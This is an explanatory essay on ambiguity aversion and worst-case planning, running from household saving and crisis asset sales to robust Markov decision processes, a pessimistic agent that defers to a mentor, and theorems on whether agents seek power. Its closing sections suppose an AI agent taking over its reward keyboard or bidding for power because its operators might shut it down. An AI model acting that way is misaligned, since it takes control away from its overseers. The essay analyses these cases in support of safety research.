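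Even a direct comparison of wealth could mislead, because people who avoid stocks earn less on their savings. Suppose the safe return is 1 percent and stocks return 7 percent on average, so a household with half its savings in stocks earns 4 percent. Over 30 years, a household that stays out of stocks would have to save about 61 percent more each year to end up with the same amount, so it could save much more and still be poorer. To detect accumulation, researchers would need to measure income and spending as well as wealth, and follow the same people for years.

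The effect could also change with age. *A life-cycle consumption model with ambiguous survival beliefs* starts from the finding that young people on average underestimate their chances of survival and old people overestimate them. In the model, people with ambiguous beliefs that follow this pattern save too little when young and hold on to their assets longer when old. Surveys might therefore suggest that ambiguity leads to accumulation among 70-year-olds but the reverse among 30-year-olds. The model matches known patterns of saving, but this does not show that people who perceive more ambiguity are more likely to save this way.

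### Flights to safe assets

Financial crises also provide evidence, because they can suddenly make familiar models look unreliable. The losses that followed Russia's 1998 default reached even US mortgage securities. Krishnamurthy (2009), in *Amplification Mechanisms in Liquidity Crises*, puts the mortgage losses that started the 2008 crisis at no more than $500 billion, but the crisis did far more damage than that.

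Krishnamurthy describes two mechanisms that could turn a small shock into a rush for safe assets, one of which is Knightian uncertainty, as in the model of trading desks he built with Caballero. The securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis had grown from less than $1 trillion in 2000 to more than $5 trillion. When they behaved unexpectedly, investors had no long record to consult, so they withdrew and looked for assets they could easily sell.

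The other mechanism does not require investors to distrust their models. Suppose a hedge fund owns one unit of an asset worth 100 and owes 90, and its lenders require it to have 10 of its own money for each unit it holds. If the price falls to 98, the fund has 8 left and can hold only 0.8 units, so it must sell a fifth of its position. If such sales push the price down to 96, it must sell a fifth of what remains. The fund moves into cash because of its debts, even if it is certain that the asset is a bargain.

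Total purchases of safe assets look much the same in both cases, but different investors sell. If debt is the cause, investors who have borrowed heavily should sell, and those with spare cash should buy. If distrust is the cause, investors with plenty of cash should also pull back, especially from new and complicated assets. Both can happen at once, in which case indebted investors find fewer buyers because those with cash are fearful.

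The US household survey provides some evidence that distrust led people to sell stocks. Among 524 people who owned stocks before the crisis, 6.7 percent, or about 35 people, sold more than they bought between October 2008 and May 2009. People whose ambiguity aversion was one standard deviation higher were 4.5 percentage points more likely to do so. Lenders' demands are unlikely to explain this, because few ordinary households buy stocks with borrowed money. But the number of sellers is small, and the researchers measured ambiguity aversion three years after the crisis survey. Dimmock and colleagues doubt that selling stocks in 2008 would change how someone bets on coloured balls in 2012. A bad experience in the crisis could still have made some people both sell and become more wary of unknown odds. In any case, selling stocks is hedging rather than accumulation.

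In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors sold even long-term US government bonds. Yields on these bonds rose for more than a week while share prices fell. A need for cash explains the sales more easily than a preference for payoffs with known odds, although investors who were unsure what the bonds would be worth a week later might also have sold them.

### Turning to prices and stated beliefs

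Economists cannot distinguish distrust of a model from patience using data on saving alone, or from risk aversion using data on portfolios alone, so they have also looked for evidence in asset prices and in what people say they expect.

Prices have the same problem as portfolios, but survey answers can show how much distrust to put into a model. When Dimmock and colleagues used their own survey this way, ambiguity attitudes raised the equity premium by only 0.3 percentage points, or by 1.2 points when they included only people who made no errors. People who like ambiguity offset much of the effect because they willingly hold the stocks that others avoid. Maenhout's robust investors, by contrast, could account for a premium of 4 to 6 percent. That larger premium requires more distrust than the survey found, but the two results do not flatly contradict each other, because a bet on coloured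 balls may not capture how uncertain people are about the economy.

Stated beliefs are more informative. A patient or risk-averse person who trusts a correct model should make forecasts that are right on average, whereas a robust agent's worst-case model is systematically pessimistic. Maenhout, Vedolin and Xing (2020), in *Generalized Robustness and Dynamic Pessimism*, compared professional forecasts of the US economy with those of a statistical model that predicts economic variables from their past values. The professionals were too pessimistic on average, and much more so in recessions.

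In Maenhout's original model, the imagined opponent lowers expected returns by the same amount every year, which does not easily explain why pessimism changes over time. Maenhout and colleagues therefore replace relative entropy with a broader family of measures, in which the penalty for distorting the agent's model can depend on what has already happened. With suitable parameters, the penalty falls after bad news, when the worst-case model looks more plausible. The agent then becomes more pessimistic in a recession and acts as if it were more risk-averse. Maenhout and colleagues report that a model with pessimism estimated from the forecasts helps match the high average return and large price swings of the US stock market.

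This approach assumes that people who distrust their models report the worst case when asked for a forecast. A robust agent might instead report its baseline and use the worst case only for decisions, as an engineer can expect a bridge to carry ordinary traffic but design it for a heavier load. Unbiased forecasts would then not be evidence against distrust. Pessimistic forecasts do not prove distrust either, because a forecaster may fully trust a single pessimistic model, and the statistical benchmark may be wrong.

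One way to tell pessimistic forecasters from those who distrust their own models would be to compare savers with borrowers. Low interest rates hurt savers and high rates hurt borrowers, so if both groups report their worst cases, savers should forecast lower rates than people with no stake in the rate, and borrowers should forecast higher ones. Shared pessimism about the economy would instead shift all the forecasts in the same direction.

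The survey evidence is mixed. Maenhout and colleagues cite Anmol Bhandari, Jaroslav Borovička and Paul Ho, who found that US households are too pessimistic about unemployment and inflation. But they also cite Klaus Adam, Dmitry Matveev and Stefan Nagel, who found that individual investors, professional investors and chief financial officers were often too optimistic in their forecasts of stock returns. This optimism is awkward for robust portfolio theory, in which the worst case for a stockholder is a low return. Either the stockholders in these surveys were not reporting their worst case, or they were not very worried about it.

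## Artificial agents that plan for the worst case

Researchers have to infer from purchases and forecasts how much households distrust their models, but engineers can program an artificial agent to plan for the worst case. They usually describe its task as a Markov decision process, in which the agent's state and action at each step determine the reward and the probability of each next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of probabilities with a set of models, and the agent uses maxmin expected utility to choose a policy for the whole task.

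### A robot and a spare battery

Suppose a robot at its base can earn 100 by crossing a field to collect a sample. It has three options:

- Cross at once, which succeeds with probability 0.8.
- Spend one period fetching a spare battery from a depot. The robot gets back with probability 0.9, and a crossing with the battery then succeeds with probability 0.95.
- Stay at the base and earn 5 every period.

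A robot that fails on either trip earns nothing more, and each period of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Staying is therefore worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Crossing with the battery is worth 95, so fetching the battery first is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 95, or about 77. A robot that trusts its model crosses at once, because that is worth 80.

Now suppose the robot allows for a chance of crossing without the battery as low as 0.4, and a chance of returning from the depot as low as 0.5. The table gives the lowest expected value of each option. In the last row, the robot also allows for a breakdown at the base, with a probability of up to 10 percent each period.

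| What the robot doubts | Cross at once | Fetch the battery first | Stay at the base | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 80 | 77 | 50 | Cross |
| Crossing without the battery | 40 | 77 | 50 | Fetch |
| The trip to the depot | 80 | 43 | 50 | Cross |
| Both trips | 40 | 43 | 50 | Stay |
| Both trips and the base | 40 | 43 | 26 | Fetch |

If a robot doubts only the unaided crossing, it accumulates by acquiring a resource that a trusting robot would do without. If it also doubts the way to the depot, it becomes passive. If it doubts the base as well, it goes to the depot again. The robot's choice depends on which transitions it doubts, so more distrust can lead to either behaviour.

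### Fears that cannot all come true

In the table, the imagined opponent picks the worst probability for each action separately. Iyengar (2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results for ordinary decision processes still hold when the sets of possible probabilities have this property, called rectangularity. The robot can therefore work backwards from the end and use the lowest value at each step. Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published a similar method in the same year. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that without such structure, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem.

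Rectangularity can make an agent too cautious, because it lets the opponent combine dangers that never occur together. Suppose the robot doubts both trips because of a single storm, which is either over the field or over the depot road. Crossing at once still has a worst case of 40, and fetching the battery has a worst case of 43. But a robot that tosses a coin to choose between them expects about 58 if the storm is over the field and 61 if it is over the road, both more than the 50 it would get by staying at the base. The coin toss is a hedge, as it was with Ellsberg's urn, but a robot that treats the two dangers as separate doesn't recognize its benefit.

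The choice of set also affects whether the agent experiments. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other never does, but the agent does not know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing at random every time guarantees 2.37, while choosing at random once and then sticking with the better action guarantees 4.29. If the set also includes every probability of reward between 0 and 1, the worst case is that each action yields the reward half the time. The agent then has no reason to experiment, because it can learn nothing useful, and the best guarantee falls back to 2.37.

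A worst-case rule can also leave open whether an agent accumulates resources. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that several policies can share the best worst-case value but perform differently under other models. For example, a robot that stays at its base might find a free battery that is useful only under its more favourable models. Taking the battery doesn't change the robot's worst-case value, so the rule allows either choice. The paper proposes breaking such ties by rejecting any policy that is dominated, meaning that another policy does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. Under this proposal, the robot would take the battery.

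### Training agents under disturbance

Trusting the baseline can lower worst-case reward even in small problems. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares a planner that trusts its baseline with a robust one on three test problems. The trusting planner's policies have worst-case average rewards of −2, −1 and 0.1, while the best possible worst-case rewards are 0, −0.075 and 0.4.

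For larger problems, engineers use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Robust versions add disturbances, such as an opponent that pushes a walking robot or corrupts its sensor readings. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 robust algorithms with 6 standard ones on simulated walking, object handling, navigation and driving. They trained each algorithm five times, then tested the resulting policies under 220 disturbances without further training.

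The robust algorithms led by 10.3 points on a normalised scale when disturbances were mildest, but by only 5.1 points when they were most severe. Both groups did worse as the disturbances grew. When two of the strongest robust algorithms faced several disturbances at once, both fell below half their undisturbed score.

These results are only partly about worst-case planning, because "robust" covers several methods. One of them, domain randomisation, trains an agent on randomly varied physical conditions, which prepares it for the average of many models. A method of this kind did best when the physics changed or actions arrived late, while one that trains the agent against an opponent did best when the disturbance affected the agent's observations or actions.

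Other experiments measure how much reward agents give up for robustness. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated running robot under strong disturbances and tested it under milder ones. The robot earned less reward than its rivals during training, but in the test it earned the most and kept within its safety limit. The lower training reward does not show how much reward caution sacrifices in calm conditions, since the training included disturbances.

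Better-chosen disturbances can reduce this drawback. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that trained against an opponent of constant strength coped well only with attacks of about that strength. Agents did better, both with and without disturbances, when they trained against opponents that adapted their attacks to preserve some of the agent's reward. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) warn that a poor approximation of the worst case can make agents too conservative.

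Active control also has risks. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) tested an expert controller that steers turbines to raise a wind farm's output. The controller did very well with accurate sensors, but under four of the opponents that falsified its readings, the farm produced little more power than one with no steering.

The benchmark gives some evidence that agents can keep a wider safety margin without becoming passive. Chen and colleagues trained a robot arm to open a drawer. Domain randomisation and a method designed for both robustness and safety each reached 99.6 percent performance. The safety method kept the arm's joints within their limits in 84 percent of trials, compared with none for domain randomisation. However, the safety method also penalises uncertain outcomes that might break the limits, so its wider margin might not come from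 worst-case planning itself.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) measures caution more directly, by recording safety margins, near misses and hard braking. None of these experiments measures whether agents gather resources, and no study appears to have tested whether agents that plan for the worst case acquire more resources than otherwise identical agents that trust their model.

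Researchers could easily build such a test from the robot's problem. They could train pairs of agents that differ only in whether an opponent disturbs them, at either the crossing or the depot road, and count the batteries each agent collects. If the table is right, only disturbing the crossing should raise the count.

### Language models and the unknown urn

Language models learn mainly from text and don't need a programmed worst-case rule, but researchers can still test them with Ellsberg's bets. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models almost always chose the urn with known odds over the one with unknown odds, far more often than people typically do.

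This is weak evidence that the models distrust probabilities in general. Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks, so a model may be repeating the usual answer. One method of steering models towards sadness also moved Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B closer to ambiguity neutrality, and a stable attitude to ambiguity should not change so easily. Both models are also small and much less capable than the leading ones of late 2026.

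Attitudes to known odds also vary between models. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found some models more risk-averse than people and others strongly risk-seeking. A more informative test of ambiguity aversion would offer a model $50 on each colour in the unknown urn instead of $100 on one. A maxmin agent has a reason to prefer the split bet, but a model that only avoids unfamiliar urns does not. Even a clear preference for the split bet would show only hedging, as in the portfolio experiment at Berkeley.

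### An agent that follows precedent

The battery robot receives its set of models from its designers. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that builds the set for itself. It starts with a list of world-models, which may be infinite, and gives each a probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it gains experience. At every step it does the following:

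1. It ranks the world-models from most to least probable.
2. It keeps models from the top of the list until their total probability exceeds a fraction β.
3. It finds the policy that the maxmin rule picks for this set.
4. It either follows the policy or lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action.

The next table shows an agent with four world-models and two plans. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a plan's value is a weighted average of future rewards.

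| World-model | Probability | Familiar plan | New plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 25% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 4% | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 1% | 0 | 0.9 |

On average the new plan is worth 0.81 and the familiar one 0.57. With β = 0.9, the agent considers only A and B and picks the new plan. With β = 0.97 it also considers C, which gives the new plan a value of zero, so it picks the familiar one. With β = 0.995 it considers all four models. Both plans then have a worst-case value of zero, and the agent always hands such decisions to the mentor.

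In other cases the agent defers at random, which lets the mentor provide experience that a pessimistic agent would not seek. The agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would achieve. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. Suppose β is 0.97, so the agent values its plan at 0.5, and the mentor would achieve 0.7 under the model and policy it draws. If the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent has a 10 percent chance of deferring.

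Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance of the agent deferring to the mentor approaches zero. Both results hold with probability 1 if the true world and the mentor's actual policy are on the agent's lists and real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter do not say how long this takes. The agent can also surpass its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin that earns 1 for heads and one half for tails, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

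### Why pessimism discourages novelty

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem is about events that have never happened. For any such event E, imagine a doomsday model that matches the true world until E happens, after which every reward is zero. Let w be the probability that the agent gives this model at the start. The chance that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

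1 − (1 − β)/w.

If w is one in a thousand, for instance, β must be 0.99999 to guarantee 99 percent.

Until E happens, the doomsday model makes the same predictions as the true model, so no observation before then can favour the true model over it. If β is high enough, the doomsday model stays in the agent's set. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers. Designers do not have to describe E or even think of it, but the list must include its doomsday model, so the programs on the list need enough computing time and memory to recognise E.

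It follows that, with at least the same probability, the agent sees no use in causing E to get more reward. This rules out some ways of gaining control. For example, Cohen and Hutter discuss an agent that might take over the keyboard its operator uses to enter rewards. If nobody has ever done this, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either.

The theorem does not rule out gathering resources when there is a precedent. Suppose the mentor has often bought batteries but has never held more than 100. Holding 101 would be unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never does it on its own initiative. But the theorem does not imply that the agent will stop at 50. If the mentor has never let the stock run out, running out would also be unprecedented, so the agent has a reason to keep buying. Pessimism therefore favours thrift when the mentor is thrifty, but it can favour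 hoarding when the mentor hoards.

### What the theorems leave open

Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. The agent would have to update a vast list of world-models and then find the best policy against the worst of them. A short list would be easier to handle but might omit the true world, in which case the theorems would not apply and the agent could be exposed to dangers it had not planned for. A list of all computable worlds would probably include the true one, but the calculation would be infeasible.

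A long list also leaves little probability for each model. If w is one in a trillion, a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be within one part in 100 trillion of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the true model gains probability. This raises the probability of the doomsday model in the same proportion, so events that take a long description may remain poorly covered. As Cohen and Hutter note, Chris Gaskett also found in 2003 that extreme pessimism did learning agents more harm than good.

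They also criticise robust Markov decision processes for needing approximately known probabilities for every transition, because nobody can estimate the probabilities around a disaster until someone has observed it. Their own agent can avoid disasters that nobody has seen, but it also avoids harmless or useful events that nobody has seen.

### Whether agents seek power by default

Many researchers worry that capable agents will seek power whatever their goals, because power helps with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes part of this argument precise. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). Tarsney draws the agent's goals at random, without favouring any outcome, and proves that the agent is more likely to choose position A than position B if A offers every lottery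 that B does and some extra ones. If A's range is wider in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses A.

Many positions do not fit this pattern. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, so neither position is more powerful for both agents. Tarsney concludes that the results predict most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

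All these results assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption. The usual defence is that agents that don't can suffer sure losses, so training will eliminate them, but Tarsney doubts this.

Part of the result carries over to maxmin agents. If an agent can choose a whole plan in advance and stick to it, extra plans cannot lower its worst-case value, because it can ignore them. But they may not raise it, since a plan that helps only under favourable models doesn't improve the worst case. A wider range of lotteries under each model also doesn't guarantee a gain, because the agent needs a single plan that does better under all its worst cases. An agent that reconsiders at every step, as an investor without limit orders does, may prefer to give up options that its later self would misuse.

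In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) reviews the formal arguments for power-seeking and finds them too weak to show that agents would disempower humanity. The review focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, under which keeping options open is optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to states. Shutdown removes options, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward assignments. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

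In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's logic, most reward assignments then favour entering the network. Either this prediction is good and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or it is bad and counting options does not reveal much about what agents will do. Thorstad also objects that the theorem counts possible goals regardless of which ones training is likely to produce.

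These objections concern the agent's goals, and Thorstad mentions the expected-utility assumption but does not pursue it. Turner and colleagues also treat the agent's goals as unknown, but assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world. Their theorem therefore does not cover an agent that doubts its knowledge of those effects. Such an agent may still seek power, but an argument that it will must be based on what it doubts.

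Suppose an agent values keeping its present position at 0.6, a successful bid for more power at 0.9, and a failed bid at 0. Its best estimate is that the bid has a 20 percent chance of failing.

| What the agent doubts | Lowest value of bidding | Lowest value of staying put | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.72 | 0.60 | Bid |
| The bid, which could fail 0 to 40% of the time | 0.54 | 0.60 | Stay put |
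| Its present position, which could be worth 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.40 | Bid |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.40 | Bid |

An agent that distrusts only the bid does not make it. If the agent also fears losing what it already has, for instance because rivals could take its resources or its operators could shut it down, it makes the bid even though the bid may fail 40 percent of the time.
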